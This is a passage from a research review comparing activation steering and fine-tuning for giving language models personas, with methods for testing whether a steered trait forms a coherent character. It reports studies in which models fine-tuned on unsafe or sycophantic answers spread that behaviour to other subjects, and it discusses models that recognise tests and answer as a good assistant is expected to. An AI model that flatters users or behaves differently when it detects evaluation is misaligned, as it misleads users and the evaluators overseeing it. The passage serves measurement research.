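Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested the Big Five with a multiple-choice questionnaire, open answers about social situations, and a classifier of writing style. For extraversion, fine-tuned models did well on the questionnaire but poorly on the other two tests, where steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt. The questionnaire result is less clear, because the paper's appendix lists extraversion among the traits for which fine-tuned models did badly on the questionnaire.

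Agreeableness was harder to steer. The vector changed the model's tone but didn't reliably produce the considerate choices that score as agreeable on the questionnaire. Prompting had a different weakness, which was that it made the model too consistent. With examples of extraversion in the prompt, the model's open answers scored 5 out of 5 in nearly every situation, whereas real extraverts vary more.

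The researchers applied each method as strongly as they could without degrading the text, so these comparisons match the methods roughly on fluency rather than on strength of the trait.

### Single traits and whole identities

Steering may be better suited to traits than to complete characters. Bas and Novak set out to compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, although their results cover only the first two. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average trait scores were:

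| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a trait affects how a model speaks, while imitating Marie Curie also requires facts about her life, which the vector doesn't supply. Steered answers were also less relevant to the question, averaging 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted answers. Even the steered models with high trait scores may therefore often have ignored what the user wanted.

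If this explanation is right, Maiya and colleagues gave steering a hard test, because they built each vector from a whole constitution and several of their personas resemble archetypes more than single traits. The sycophantic persona is an exception, but their published win rates are averages over all 11 personas.

### How far a trait spreads

A fine-tuned trait can also be confined to some subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, found a simple way to predict how often the same behaviour appears on another:

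z(rate elsewhere) = a + b × z(rate on the training subject)

Here z, the probit, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Each pair of subjects, such as medicine and do-it-yourself (DIY), has its own a and b.

The line depended surprisingly little on the model or the training. Changing the learning rate, the number of training rounds or the size of the adapter mostly moved a model along the same line. A model trained more gently would give unsafe DIY advice less often, but mainly because it also gave unsafe medical advice less often. Mukherjee and colleagues could fit the line to four models and use it to predict the fifth, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

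Which layers they trained did change the line for unsafe advice. From medicine to DIY, b was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The table shows what such a difference can mean, using the invented values a = −0.5 and b = 0.6 or 0.35:

| Unsafe answers on the training subject | Unsafe answers elsewhere, b = 0.6 | Unsafe answers elsewhere, b = 0.35 |
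| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 61% | 48% |

For example, 90% becomes z = 1.28, and −0.5 + 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27, which converts back to 61%. A lower b limits the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

The real results followed this pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues paired models trained in early layers with models trained in late layers that were about equally unsafe on the training subject. The median drop in unsafe answers on other subjects from training late layers instead of early ones was only 2 points across all pairs, but 28 points among pairs that were unsafe at least half the time on the training subject.

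For sycophancy, a was close to 0 and b close to 1 whichever layers were trained, so a model that flattered users on 90% of law questions would flatter them about as often on finance or sport. By this measure, fine-tuned sycophancy is more uniform across subjects than fine-tuned unsafe advice.

The rates depend heavily on the judge. On the same medical and DIY answers, the main judge classified 25.4% as unsafe, while a GPT-4o judge with a stricter definition classified 4.3% as misaligned. The line and the difference between early and late layers appeared with both judges, so they are more trustworthy than any single rate.

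The effect of layer depth may have little to do with character. Training the late layers of Qwen2.5-14B on a reading test with fixed correct answers also gave a lower b.

### Steering at different depths

Mukherjee and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-14B towards unsafe advice, at many layers and seven strengths. They made the steering vectors by contrasting bad and good medical advice in a version of the model fine-tuned on the bad advice. They then added these vectors to the original model.

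Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, while steering near the beginning or end often produced few. When the researchers fitted the same line to the steering results at each layer, b varied erratically with depth. The layer at which a vector best brings out a trait is therefore a poor predictor of how far the trait will spread if someone trains that layer.

These results don't show which method makes a trait more uniform across subjects. The slopes for steering were too noisy, and the researchers didn't steer sycophancy, the trait that spread most evenly under fine-tuning. The same measurement could settle the question by comparing a steered and a fine-tuned model that gave unsafe medical advice equally often. The one that gave unsafe advice more often on other subjects would have the more uniform persona.

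### Staying in character over 15 turns

A persona that holds for one answer may still fade during a conversation. *Persona Cartography* (2026), the source of the single-trait adapters described earlier, tested this on a small scale in Llama-3.1-8B by lowering openness in three ways and scoring the trait throughout 20 conversations per method, each 15 turns long. The researchers chose openness because they suspected it was related to a model's willingness to play roles.

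A system prompt lowered openness at first, but openness then drifted back to its usual level. An adapter kept it low throughout, as did activation capping, the method Lu and colleagues used to keep models close to the default assistant. The adapter's output was slightly more fluent from the start.

This is fair evidence that a prompt's effect can fade while the effect of a change inside the model lasts. The researchers didn't match the three methods for strength, so only the stability of each score is meaningful. The test also covered only one trait in one direction.

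The result also may not apply to ordinary steering. Unlike capping, a fixed vector doesn't push harder as the model drifts further, so by Bigelow and colleagues' formula a long conversation could eventually outweigh it.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The fairest comparison so far suggests that the two methods behave much alike when the conditions are the same. *Why Steering Works* compares steering vectors, low-rank adapters and direct changes to the weights, all at the same layer of a model and trained with the same objectives. The researchers multiplied each change by a range of strengths and measured how probable the model found two prepared answers, one with the trait and one without. From these probabilities, P₁ and P₂, they calculated

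preference = ln(P₁ / P₂)

utility = ln((P₁ + P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂))

Preference measures how strongly the model leans towards the trait, and utility measures how likely it is to give either sensible answer. Suppose the probability of the answer that shows the trait (P₁) is 30% and that of the other answer (P₂) is 10%. Preference is then ln 3 = 1.10, and the combined probability is 40%. If a stronger push changes the figures to 18% and 2%, preference doubles to 2.20, but the combined probability falls to 20%, so the model is more likely to write something other than these two answers.

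All three methods produced similar curves. Preference rose steadily at low strengths and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero and fell as strength increased. The differences in other experiments may therefore come less from the choice between vectors and weights than from the examples, layers and strengths used. But the test used prepared answers, so it can't show whether steering or fine-tuning gives a model the same character across topics.

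Comparing methods at unequal strengths is the easiest way to get a misleading result. On the invented line above, with b = 0.6, a method that makes 90% of medical answers unsafe would make 61% of other answers unsafe, while a method that makes 60% of medical answers unsafe would make 36% of other answers unsafe. The first would appear to spread the trait much further, although both follow the same line.

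Researchers could avoid this by adjusting both methods until each produced the trait equally often on one set of questions, then comparing them on others. They can adjust fine-tuning after training too, by scaling the change in weights, as *Personality Vector* (2025) does for the Big Five. If fluency still differed at equal trait strength, the researchers should report that as a finding alongside the trait scores.

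Both methods should also learn from the same examples. Maiya and colleagues trained each persona on about 14 million tokens, but built their steering vectors from many answers to one prompt, "please talk about anything", with and without the constitution. A vector built from the full training set might have captured more of the character, or it might not, since a single direction can represent only a limited amount. Finding out would require a comparison with equal data.

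The methods should also be compared at the same layer. Because the best layer for steering may not be the best one for training, a second comparison with each method at its own best layer would be reasonable. The judge should be a model that didn't write any of the training examples, and people should check some of its decisions.

The clearest test would compare steering with the smallest possible adapter, one of rank 1. *Persona Cartography* found that its adapters still produced strong traits when reduced to that size. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, a steering vector can be seen as a rank-1 adapter restricted to a single direction. Unlike the vector, a rank-1 adapter can shift activations more on some inputs than on others. If both learned from the same examples at the same layer, a difference between the resulting personas would show whether adjusting the shift to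 the context helps a persona hold together.

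## How could coherence be tested?

A test of coherence has to distinguish models that show the same amount of a trait on average but differ in how well it fits the rest of their behaviour. It could have six steps:

1. Define the trait, along with the neighbouring traits that people could mistake for it.
2. Choose contexts that played no part in making the steering vector or the training examples.
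3. Adjust steering and fine-tuning until both show the trait equally strongly, at equal fluency, on a separate set of questions.
4. Measure wording, choices and self-report separately in every context.
5. Score traits that nobody meant to change.
6. Repeat everything with new questions and newly generated answers.

### The trait and its near misses

Agreeableness is easy to confuse with sycophancy, even for people. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The sycophancy ratings had three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. In two samples, ratings of uncritical agreement correlated with ratings of agreeableness at 0.48 and 0.32. Ratings of obsequiousness correlated with agreeableness less strongly,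 at 0.29 and 0.04.

A model may score high on agreeableness partly because it fails to disagree. The test needs cases where an agreeable model would answer differently from one that just avoids disagreement, such as when an upset user has also made an arithmetic mistake. An agreeable model can comfort the user and still correct the mistake. Buchan's dual-stance questions serve the same purpose.

### Choosing contexts

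Contexts may be better defined by what happens in a conversation than by its subject, such as coding, email or medicine. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) warn against a similar problem in research on people. Psychologists had often compared behavior across places such as dining halls and playgrounds, but events that can happen in any of these places, such as being teased, more often matter to a person.

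Researchers at a children's summer camp found such features by asking children and staff to describe other children and noting the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". For a language model, the features might include the user being upset, being mistaken, or wanting help with something harmful. Each can occur in a conversation about code or medicine. The test should also include changes that give the model no reason to behave differently, such as swapping the letters that label two answers.

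Wording, choices and self-report need separate measurements. A judge can score the wording with the decision removed from the answer, and a simple program can record the choice, such as the number of dollars given. To test for a lasting self-description, the self-report should come from a new conversation. Asking in the same conversation instead tests whether the model can describe what it has just done.

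### Controls

Each control addresses a different alternative explanation:

| Control | What it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| A random vector of the same length, added at the same layer | Any push of that size would have had the same effect |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | Any further training would have had the same effect |
| A character described in the prompt, without steering | The contexts give the trait no chance to show |

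A single random vector might happen to affect the trait, so one isn't enough. With 20 or more, the researcher can see whether the real vector's effect lies outside the range that random ones produce. Random vectors are still a lenient control, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little to do with anything the model represents. For a stricter control, the researcher could build a vector with the usual contrast method but shuffle which answers count as showing the trait, then rescale it to the real vector's length.

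Fine-tuned models need the neutral control because training can make a model's character drift even without a target trait. The prompted character also serves as an example of how an agreeable character might vary between contexts, as described below.

### Five measures

The trait shift in context c is the trait score with steering minus the score without it. If d_c is that shift, d̄ is the average shift and k is the number of contexts, then

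spread = √(Σ(d_c − d̄)² / k)

This is the standard deviation of the shifts. A spread of 0 means that the trait rose by the same amount everywhere.

The say–do gap compares two scores that may have different units, such as a rating out of 100 and a sum of money. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of that score among unsteered models makes them comparable:

say–do gap = (change in wording / σ_wording) − (change in choices / σ_choices)

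Suppose the wording score rises by 40 points when σ_wording is 20, and the gift rises by $15 when σ_choices is $15. These are shifts of 2 and 1 standard deviations, so the gap is 1 standard deviation. Researchers should average the absolute gap over contexts, because otherwise gaps of 1 and −1 would cancel out.

For self-report, the natural measure is the correlation, r, between the change in what models say about themselves and the change in what they do, across many steered versions. The average difference between the two changes is also necessary, since a model can understate every change and still have a high correlation. Unreliable measurements lower a correlation, and the standard correction is

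corrected r = r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of behaviour score)

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found that human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for this raised the correlation between self-report and behaviour from 0.40 to 0.71. For the other four traits, the corrected correlations lay between −0.18 and 0.26, so noisy ratings can't explain why those self-reports failed to match behaviour.

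Specificity compares changes in other traits with the change in the target, with all changes in standard deviations:

specificity = 1 − √(mean of squared untargeted changes) / |target change|

If the target trait rises by 2 and three other traits change by 0.5, −0.5 and 1, the root mean square of the other changes is 0.71, so specificity is 1 − 0.71/2 = 0.65. Specificity doesn't measure coherence, so the researcher should also compare the pattern of untargeted changes with the pattern in the prompted character.

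The shifts across contexts form a profile, and its repeatability is the correlation between profiles from two independent sets of questions. When the two sets are halves of a larger one, this correlation understates the repeatability of the full set's profile. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this. Liu and colleagues applied it to unsteered models' profiles within one kind of situation, which raised the average correlation from 0.93 to 0.96.

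### A worked example

Suppose a researcher steers two models towards agreeableness and measures the shift in four contexts. The numbers in this example are invented. The standardised columns show each shift divided by the standard deviation of unsteered models' scores in that context.

| Context | Model A, points | Model B, points | Standard deviation among unsteered models | Model A, standardised | Model B, standardised |
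| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 3.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22 | −5 | 10 | 2.20 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Mean | 20 | 20 | | 1.82 | 0.85 |
| Spread | 1.4 | 20.6 | | 1.19 | 0.80 |

Both models became more agreeable by an average of 20 points. Model A changed by a similar amount in every context, while model B changed greatly in two contexts and hardly at all in the others.

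But each measured shift is only an estimate. Suppose the shift varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 40 points. With four questions per context, the standard error (the typical error in the measured shift) is 40/√4 = 20 points. If the true shift were identical in all four contexts, chance would still produce a spread of about √(3/4) × 20 = 17.3 points. A spread as large as model B's would occur in about 24% of such experiments, so it would be weak evidence of real variation.

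With 100 questions per context, the standard error is 4 points and chance alone would produce a spread of only about 3.5, so model B's variation is clearly real. Model A's spread of 1.4 is smaller than chance would typically produce, which is consistent with no real variation or with a few points of it. If model A had produced such even results with just four questions per context, the researcher should suspect that the judge gave almost every answer the same score, because four estimates with errors of 20 points would land that close together less than once in a thousand experiments.

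The standardised columns show how the results change if the scales are unequal. Unsteered models barely differ in context 2, so model A's 18-point shift there is very large relative to the variation among them. In standard deviations, model A has the larger spread, 1.19 against 0.80. Model B is still more uneven relative to its average shift (0.94 against 0.66), but much less so than when shifts are measured in points. The two models' average shifts also no longer match, so two methods matched in points may be unequal in standard deviations.

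Model B's shift in context 3 is negative on either scale, so that reversal is stronger evidence than the differences in size.

### How many contexts, judges and runs?

Generalizability theory is a method for finding which parts of a measurement cause the most error. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) treats every observation as a sample from all the observations that would have been equally acceptable. It gives the example of measuring how aggressive someone typically is, regardless of who is watching and who the person is with. The ideal figure, the "universe score", is the person's average over every combination of observer and companion. Observers and companions are "facets" of the measurement, and each can introduce error.

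The method divides the variation in scores into components. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, illustrate this with 20 survivors of a disaster. Two interviewers questioned each survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors, which is what the researchers wanted to measure, was 1.84. Another 1.82 came from interviewers getting different information from particular survivors, 0.27 from raters disagreeing about particular survivors, and 1.58 from everything else. With n_i interviewers and n_r raters, the generalizability coefficient is

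1.84 / (1.84 + 1.82/n_i + 0.27/n_r + 1.58/(n_i × n_r))

This gives 0.33 for one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 for two of each. With two interviewers, the value can't exceed 0.67 however many raters there are, because extra raters don't average out the differences between interviewers.

The same limit applies to language models that judge other models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) divides scores into components for the system, the question, the judge and the repeated run. If a judge happens to favour one system, only adding more judges will reduce that error, so an experiment with thousands of questions and one judge can give a precise but wrong comparison. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats prompts as a facet too, with three common ways of prompting as a sample from the wider range that researchers might have used.

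The most important component for coherence is the interaction between model and context, meaning how much a model departs from its own average in a particular context. Whether this counts as error depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how agreeable a model is in general can treat the contexts as a random sample and the interaction as error. But if the contexts are fixed because the model will only be used in those, Gleser and colleagues count the interaction as part of the universe score.

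Each combination of model and context must be run more than once to separate a real interaction from noise. With a single run, a model's lasting response to a context looks the same as random fluctuation, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs. Estimates of the variance between models are also unreliable when an experiment includes only a few models, as most steering experiments do.

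### A real character also varies

The main objection to using spread is that a good character should respond to circumstances. Suppose the four contexts in the example were an upset friend, a user who is wrong about a fact, a bully making demands, and a neighbour asking a favour. Model B became much warmer towards the friend and the neighbour, barely changed with the mistaken user, and was slightly firmer with the bully. A sensible, agreeable person might behave the same way, whereas Model A became just as accommodating to the bully as to the friend.

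Mischel and Shoda describe how to tell such a pattern from random inconsistency. At the summer camp, researchers observed children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each and recorded how they behaved in five situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult praised them. They compared each child with the average child in the same situation. Without this step, every child would seem to have a stable pattern because most children are more aggressive when someone teases them.

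They then compared each child's profile in two separate samples of the same situations. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. This child's two profiles correlated at 0.89. The average correlations across children were lower: 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. People's if–then patterns are only moderately stable, so a steered model shouldn't have to repeat its profile perfectly to count as coherent.

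Suppose the researcher tests model B again with new questions. Shifts of 40, 8, −2 and 34 would have a correlation of 0.998 with the first profile, while shifts of 10, 40, 25 and 5 would have a correlation of −0.80. The average shift is 20 in both cases, but the first result suggests a pattern and the second a fracture. Model A might have a low correlation without being fractured, because its profile is nearly flat and the differences within it are mostly noise. The correlation is therefore informative only when the shifts vary more than they would by chance.

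Four contexts are too few to tell whether two profiles are related. If two profiles of four normally distributed numbers are unrelated, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so a value of 0.8 or more will turn up one time in ten. With 20 contexts, a correlation above about 0.44 is unlikely to arise by chance. The camp researchers could use five situations because they averaged over many children.

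Repeatability alone doesn't prove that there is a character, either. A vector that pushes the model towards whichever answer is labelled A will produce the same odd profile every time. The researcher therefore also describes an agreeable person in the prompt of an unsteered model, measures the shifts in the same contexts, and compares this reference character's profile with those of the steered models. If the reference character shifts by 40, 8, −10 and 30, its profile has a correlation of 0.99 with model B's and −0.33 with model A's.

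Prompted characters are an imperfect reference because they are often more uniform than people. Prompting with several descriptions of the character is better than using one. People could also predict, without seeing any results, how an agreeable character would change in each context. If their predictions disagree with the prompted characters, the steered model shouldn't fail the test for differing from only one of them.

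Some researchers already adjust steering to the situation. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) looked, separately for each of 30 topics, for individual units, or neurons, that were more active when a prompt asked for a trait than when it asked for the opposite. In a simplified map of these neurons' activity, the most distant topics for a single trait were about as far apart as different traits. Their method steers mainly the neurons associated with topics similar to the current question. But they count lower variance in the trait score as better, so their evaluation would penalise a model for treating the friend and the bully differently.

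If–then patterns may also affect self-reports. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students' conscientiousness. Students who considered themselves consistent were not significantly more consistent across situations than the others, but their if–then profiles were more stable. The average correlation was near 0.5 for these students and near zero for the rest. A model that calls itself agreeable might also be describing an if–then pattern. Its answers to questions such as "How do you respond when a user is rude?" could be compared with its behaviour more directly than a general statement could.

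Together, the measures distinguish a patterned character from a fractured one, and both from the results that the separate-dials and shallow-features explanations predict:

| Measure | Patterned character | One trait with its own dial | Change of style only | Fractured persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread across contexts | Larger than chance | Small | Larger where tone is free to vary | Larger than chance |
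| Profile in new samples | Repeats | Little to repeat | Repeats | Doesn't repeat, or follows irrelevant details |
| Match with the reference character | Close in wording and choices | Close on the target trait only | Close in wording only | Poor |
| Say–do gap | Small | Small | Large | Large, or changes sign between contexts |
| Self-report | Matches the pattern | May not change | Matches the tone | Contradicts behaviour |
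| Untargeted traits | Change as the reference character's do | Barely change | Change if their scores depend on tone | Change in conflicting ways |

A patterned character would be the strongest evidence for persona selection, especially if someone had predicted the pattern in advance. A fractured persona would be weaker evidence against it, since the theory allows a model to switch between characters. A researcher could check for such switching by testing whether answers are consistent within each conversation and vary only between conversations.

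### Do the measures capture the trait?

All of this assumes that agreeableness scores measure agreeableness. To check this, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and correlating all the scores with one another. They treat each test as a combination of a trait and a method, because the method also affects the score.

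One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which measured courtesy and honesty by asking classmates and by a word-association test:

| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
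| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with itself. The validity diagonal contains the correlations between different measures of the same trait, here 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- The correlations on the validity diagonal should be well above zero.
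- Each should be higher than correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
- Each should also be higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

The schoolchildren's scores fail badly. The word test for courtesy agreed slightly better with classmates' ratings of honesty (0.14) than with their ratings of courtesy (0.13). Classmates' ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.74, almost as high as the ratings' reliabilities. Someone with only those ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest, when the classmates may just have been rating how much they liked each child.

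Researchers could measure agreeableness, sycophancy and honesty in steered models by having a judge rate the wording, recording the models' choices and collecting self-reports. If the judge's agreeableness ratings correlate at 0.8 with its sycophancy ratings but at only 0.2 with agreeable choices, the ratings mainly reflect writing style. The correlations should come from many models steered at similar strengths, because in a mix of strongly steered and unsteered models, all the scores that respond to steering will correlate with one another.

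Campbell and Fiske regard agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different ones as evidence of validity. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied their multitrait-multimethod matrix to two Big Five questionnaires. It required the correlation between the two measures of a trait to exceed the correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. That is a demanding standard for telling traits apart, but both questionnaires were self-reports, so passing would be weak evidence about behaviour.

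Automatic scores for the same trait can also be almost unrelated. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two methods of scoring psychological traits from text had an average correlation of 0.06 between their scores for the same trait. The paper attributes this to the methods giving different absolute values. But a correlation doesn't depend on absolute values, so it's more likely that at least one method doesn't measure what its labels suggest.

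### Judges that reward rhetoric

A judge reads text, so its score measures how agreeable the model seems. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such scores as perceived personality and doesn't claim to measure true personality. The distinction mattered in Sun and Zhang's games, where the judge rated answers as more forgiving even though the choices in them had become less forgiving.

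Judges can also show a halo effect, in which their impression of one quality influences their ratings of another. Campbell and Fiske cite a case from 1920 in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. In a steering experiment, a halo effect would look like spillover from the steered trait to other traits.

Evidence is mixed on how serious this is for language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo, which is how far ratings of an essay's different qualities move together after accounting for the essay's quality. The typical LLM judge had a halo of 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The typical judge was therefore no worse than the human raters, although rating essays is a different task from rating personality.

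Rehani and colleagues' results are more worrying. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated chatbots instructed to be sycophantic about 0.4 points higher for excitement than the others. Three language models rated them 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. Obvious flattery may have raised the models' excitement scores. But the models also rated many more conversations than the people did and received examples of what each score meant, so these differences could also explain the gap.

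Length and style can also affect judges' ratings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. An experiment that relied on judges alone could therefore find a match between self-report and behaviour that people wouldn't see. Averaging ratings from several judges doesn't remove a bias they all share.

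Feng and colleagues offer evidence that judges are reliable. On 200 answers, their judge's trait scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts. But the answers covered the full range of each trait, so the agreement is little evidence that the judge can measure small differences. Izawa and colleagues' check of their judge has the same limitation.

Researchers can test a judge by editing answers. For example, they could take an answer that explains a $10 gift in generous language and change only the amount, to $60. If the altruism score barely rises, the judge is scoring the explanation. They could then keep the amount and make the explanation blunt, to see how much tone contributes. It would also help to score each trait in a separate request, so that one rating doesn't influence another, and to have people check answers from every context.

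### Ceilings and narrow scales

Trait scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation for scores with an average of m is √(m × (100 − m)). This maximum is 50 when the average is 50, but only 14 when the average is 98. A method that pushes every score close to 100 will therefore seem very consistent, even if the answers differ in ways the scale can't measure.

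Wei and colleagues scored each end of a trait from 1 to 5 and added the two scores, for a maximum of 10. On one set of questions, fine-tuned models averaged 9.61 with a variance of 0.49, while models steered by adding a vector averaged 8.20 with a variance of 2.10. Fine-tuning looks more consistent, but its scores had much less room to vary because their average was so close to the maximum.

Low variance can also mean that steering did nothing. On another set of questions, the added vector produced the lowest variance for any trait or method, 0.33, for conscientiousness, but this was also one of the least successful results. The average score was 6.13, and a model that ignored steering would score about 6, because its score for one end of the trait and its reversed score for the other would add up to 6.

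Judges can narrow the scale further. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models favoured middle scores over extreme ones. If a judge does this more in some contexts than in others, equal changes in behaviour will look unequal. Researchers can reduce the problem by starting from models with a moderate level of the trait, steering in both directions, and including questions that even a very agreeable character would find difficult. They should also publish the full distribution of scores, since an average can't show how many answers reached the end of the scale.

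### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may give the answers expected of a good assistant. This is most likely with questionnaires, because their purpose is obvious and their items are often in the training data. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites research showing that models give socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires, and that more capable models show a stronger bias. Its own results depended heavily on question format, as direct statements and short scenarios about the same behaviours ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

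Standard economic games have a similar weakness. A model has probably read many accounts of the Dictator Game, including what a generous player does, so its choice may reflect what it knows about the game. In a disguised version, the model could divide a bonus between two teams as one step in a longer office task. If steering makes the model generous in the named game but not in the office task, its generosity may be a result of the test.

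Comparing steered models with unsteered ones doesn't fully remove this problem, because steering might change how readily a model recognises a test or how strongly it tends to give the answer the tester seems to want. The researcher should therefore give both models an obvious and a disguised version of each test and compare how much the disguise changes each model's choices. Removing test-like features one at a time, such as numbered options or the name "Agent 2", would show which of them affect those choices.

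Repeating the same test won't show whether a model's answers are misleading, because the model can give the same misleading answers every time. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. The answers were repeatable enough to identify a model from its profile, but the profiles also depended on the language and the prompt. New samples should therefore include new wording, new formats and, where possible, another language.
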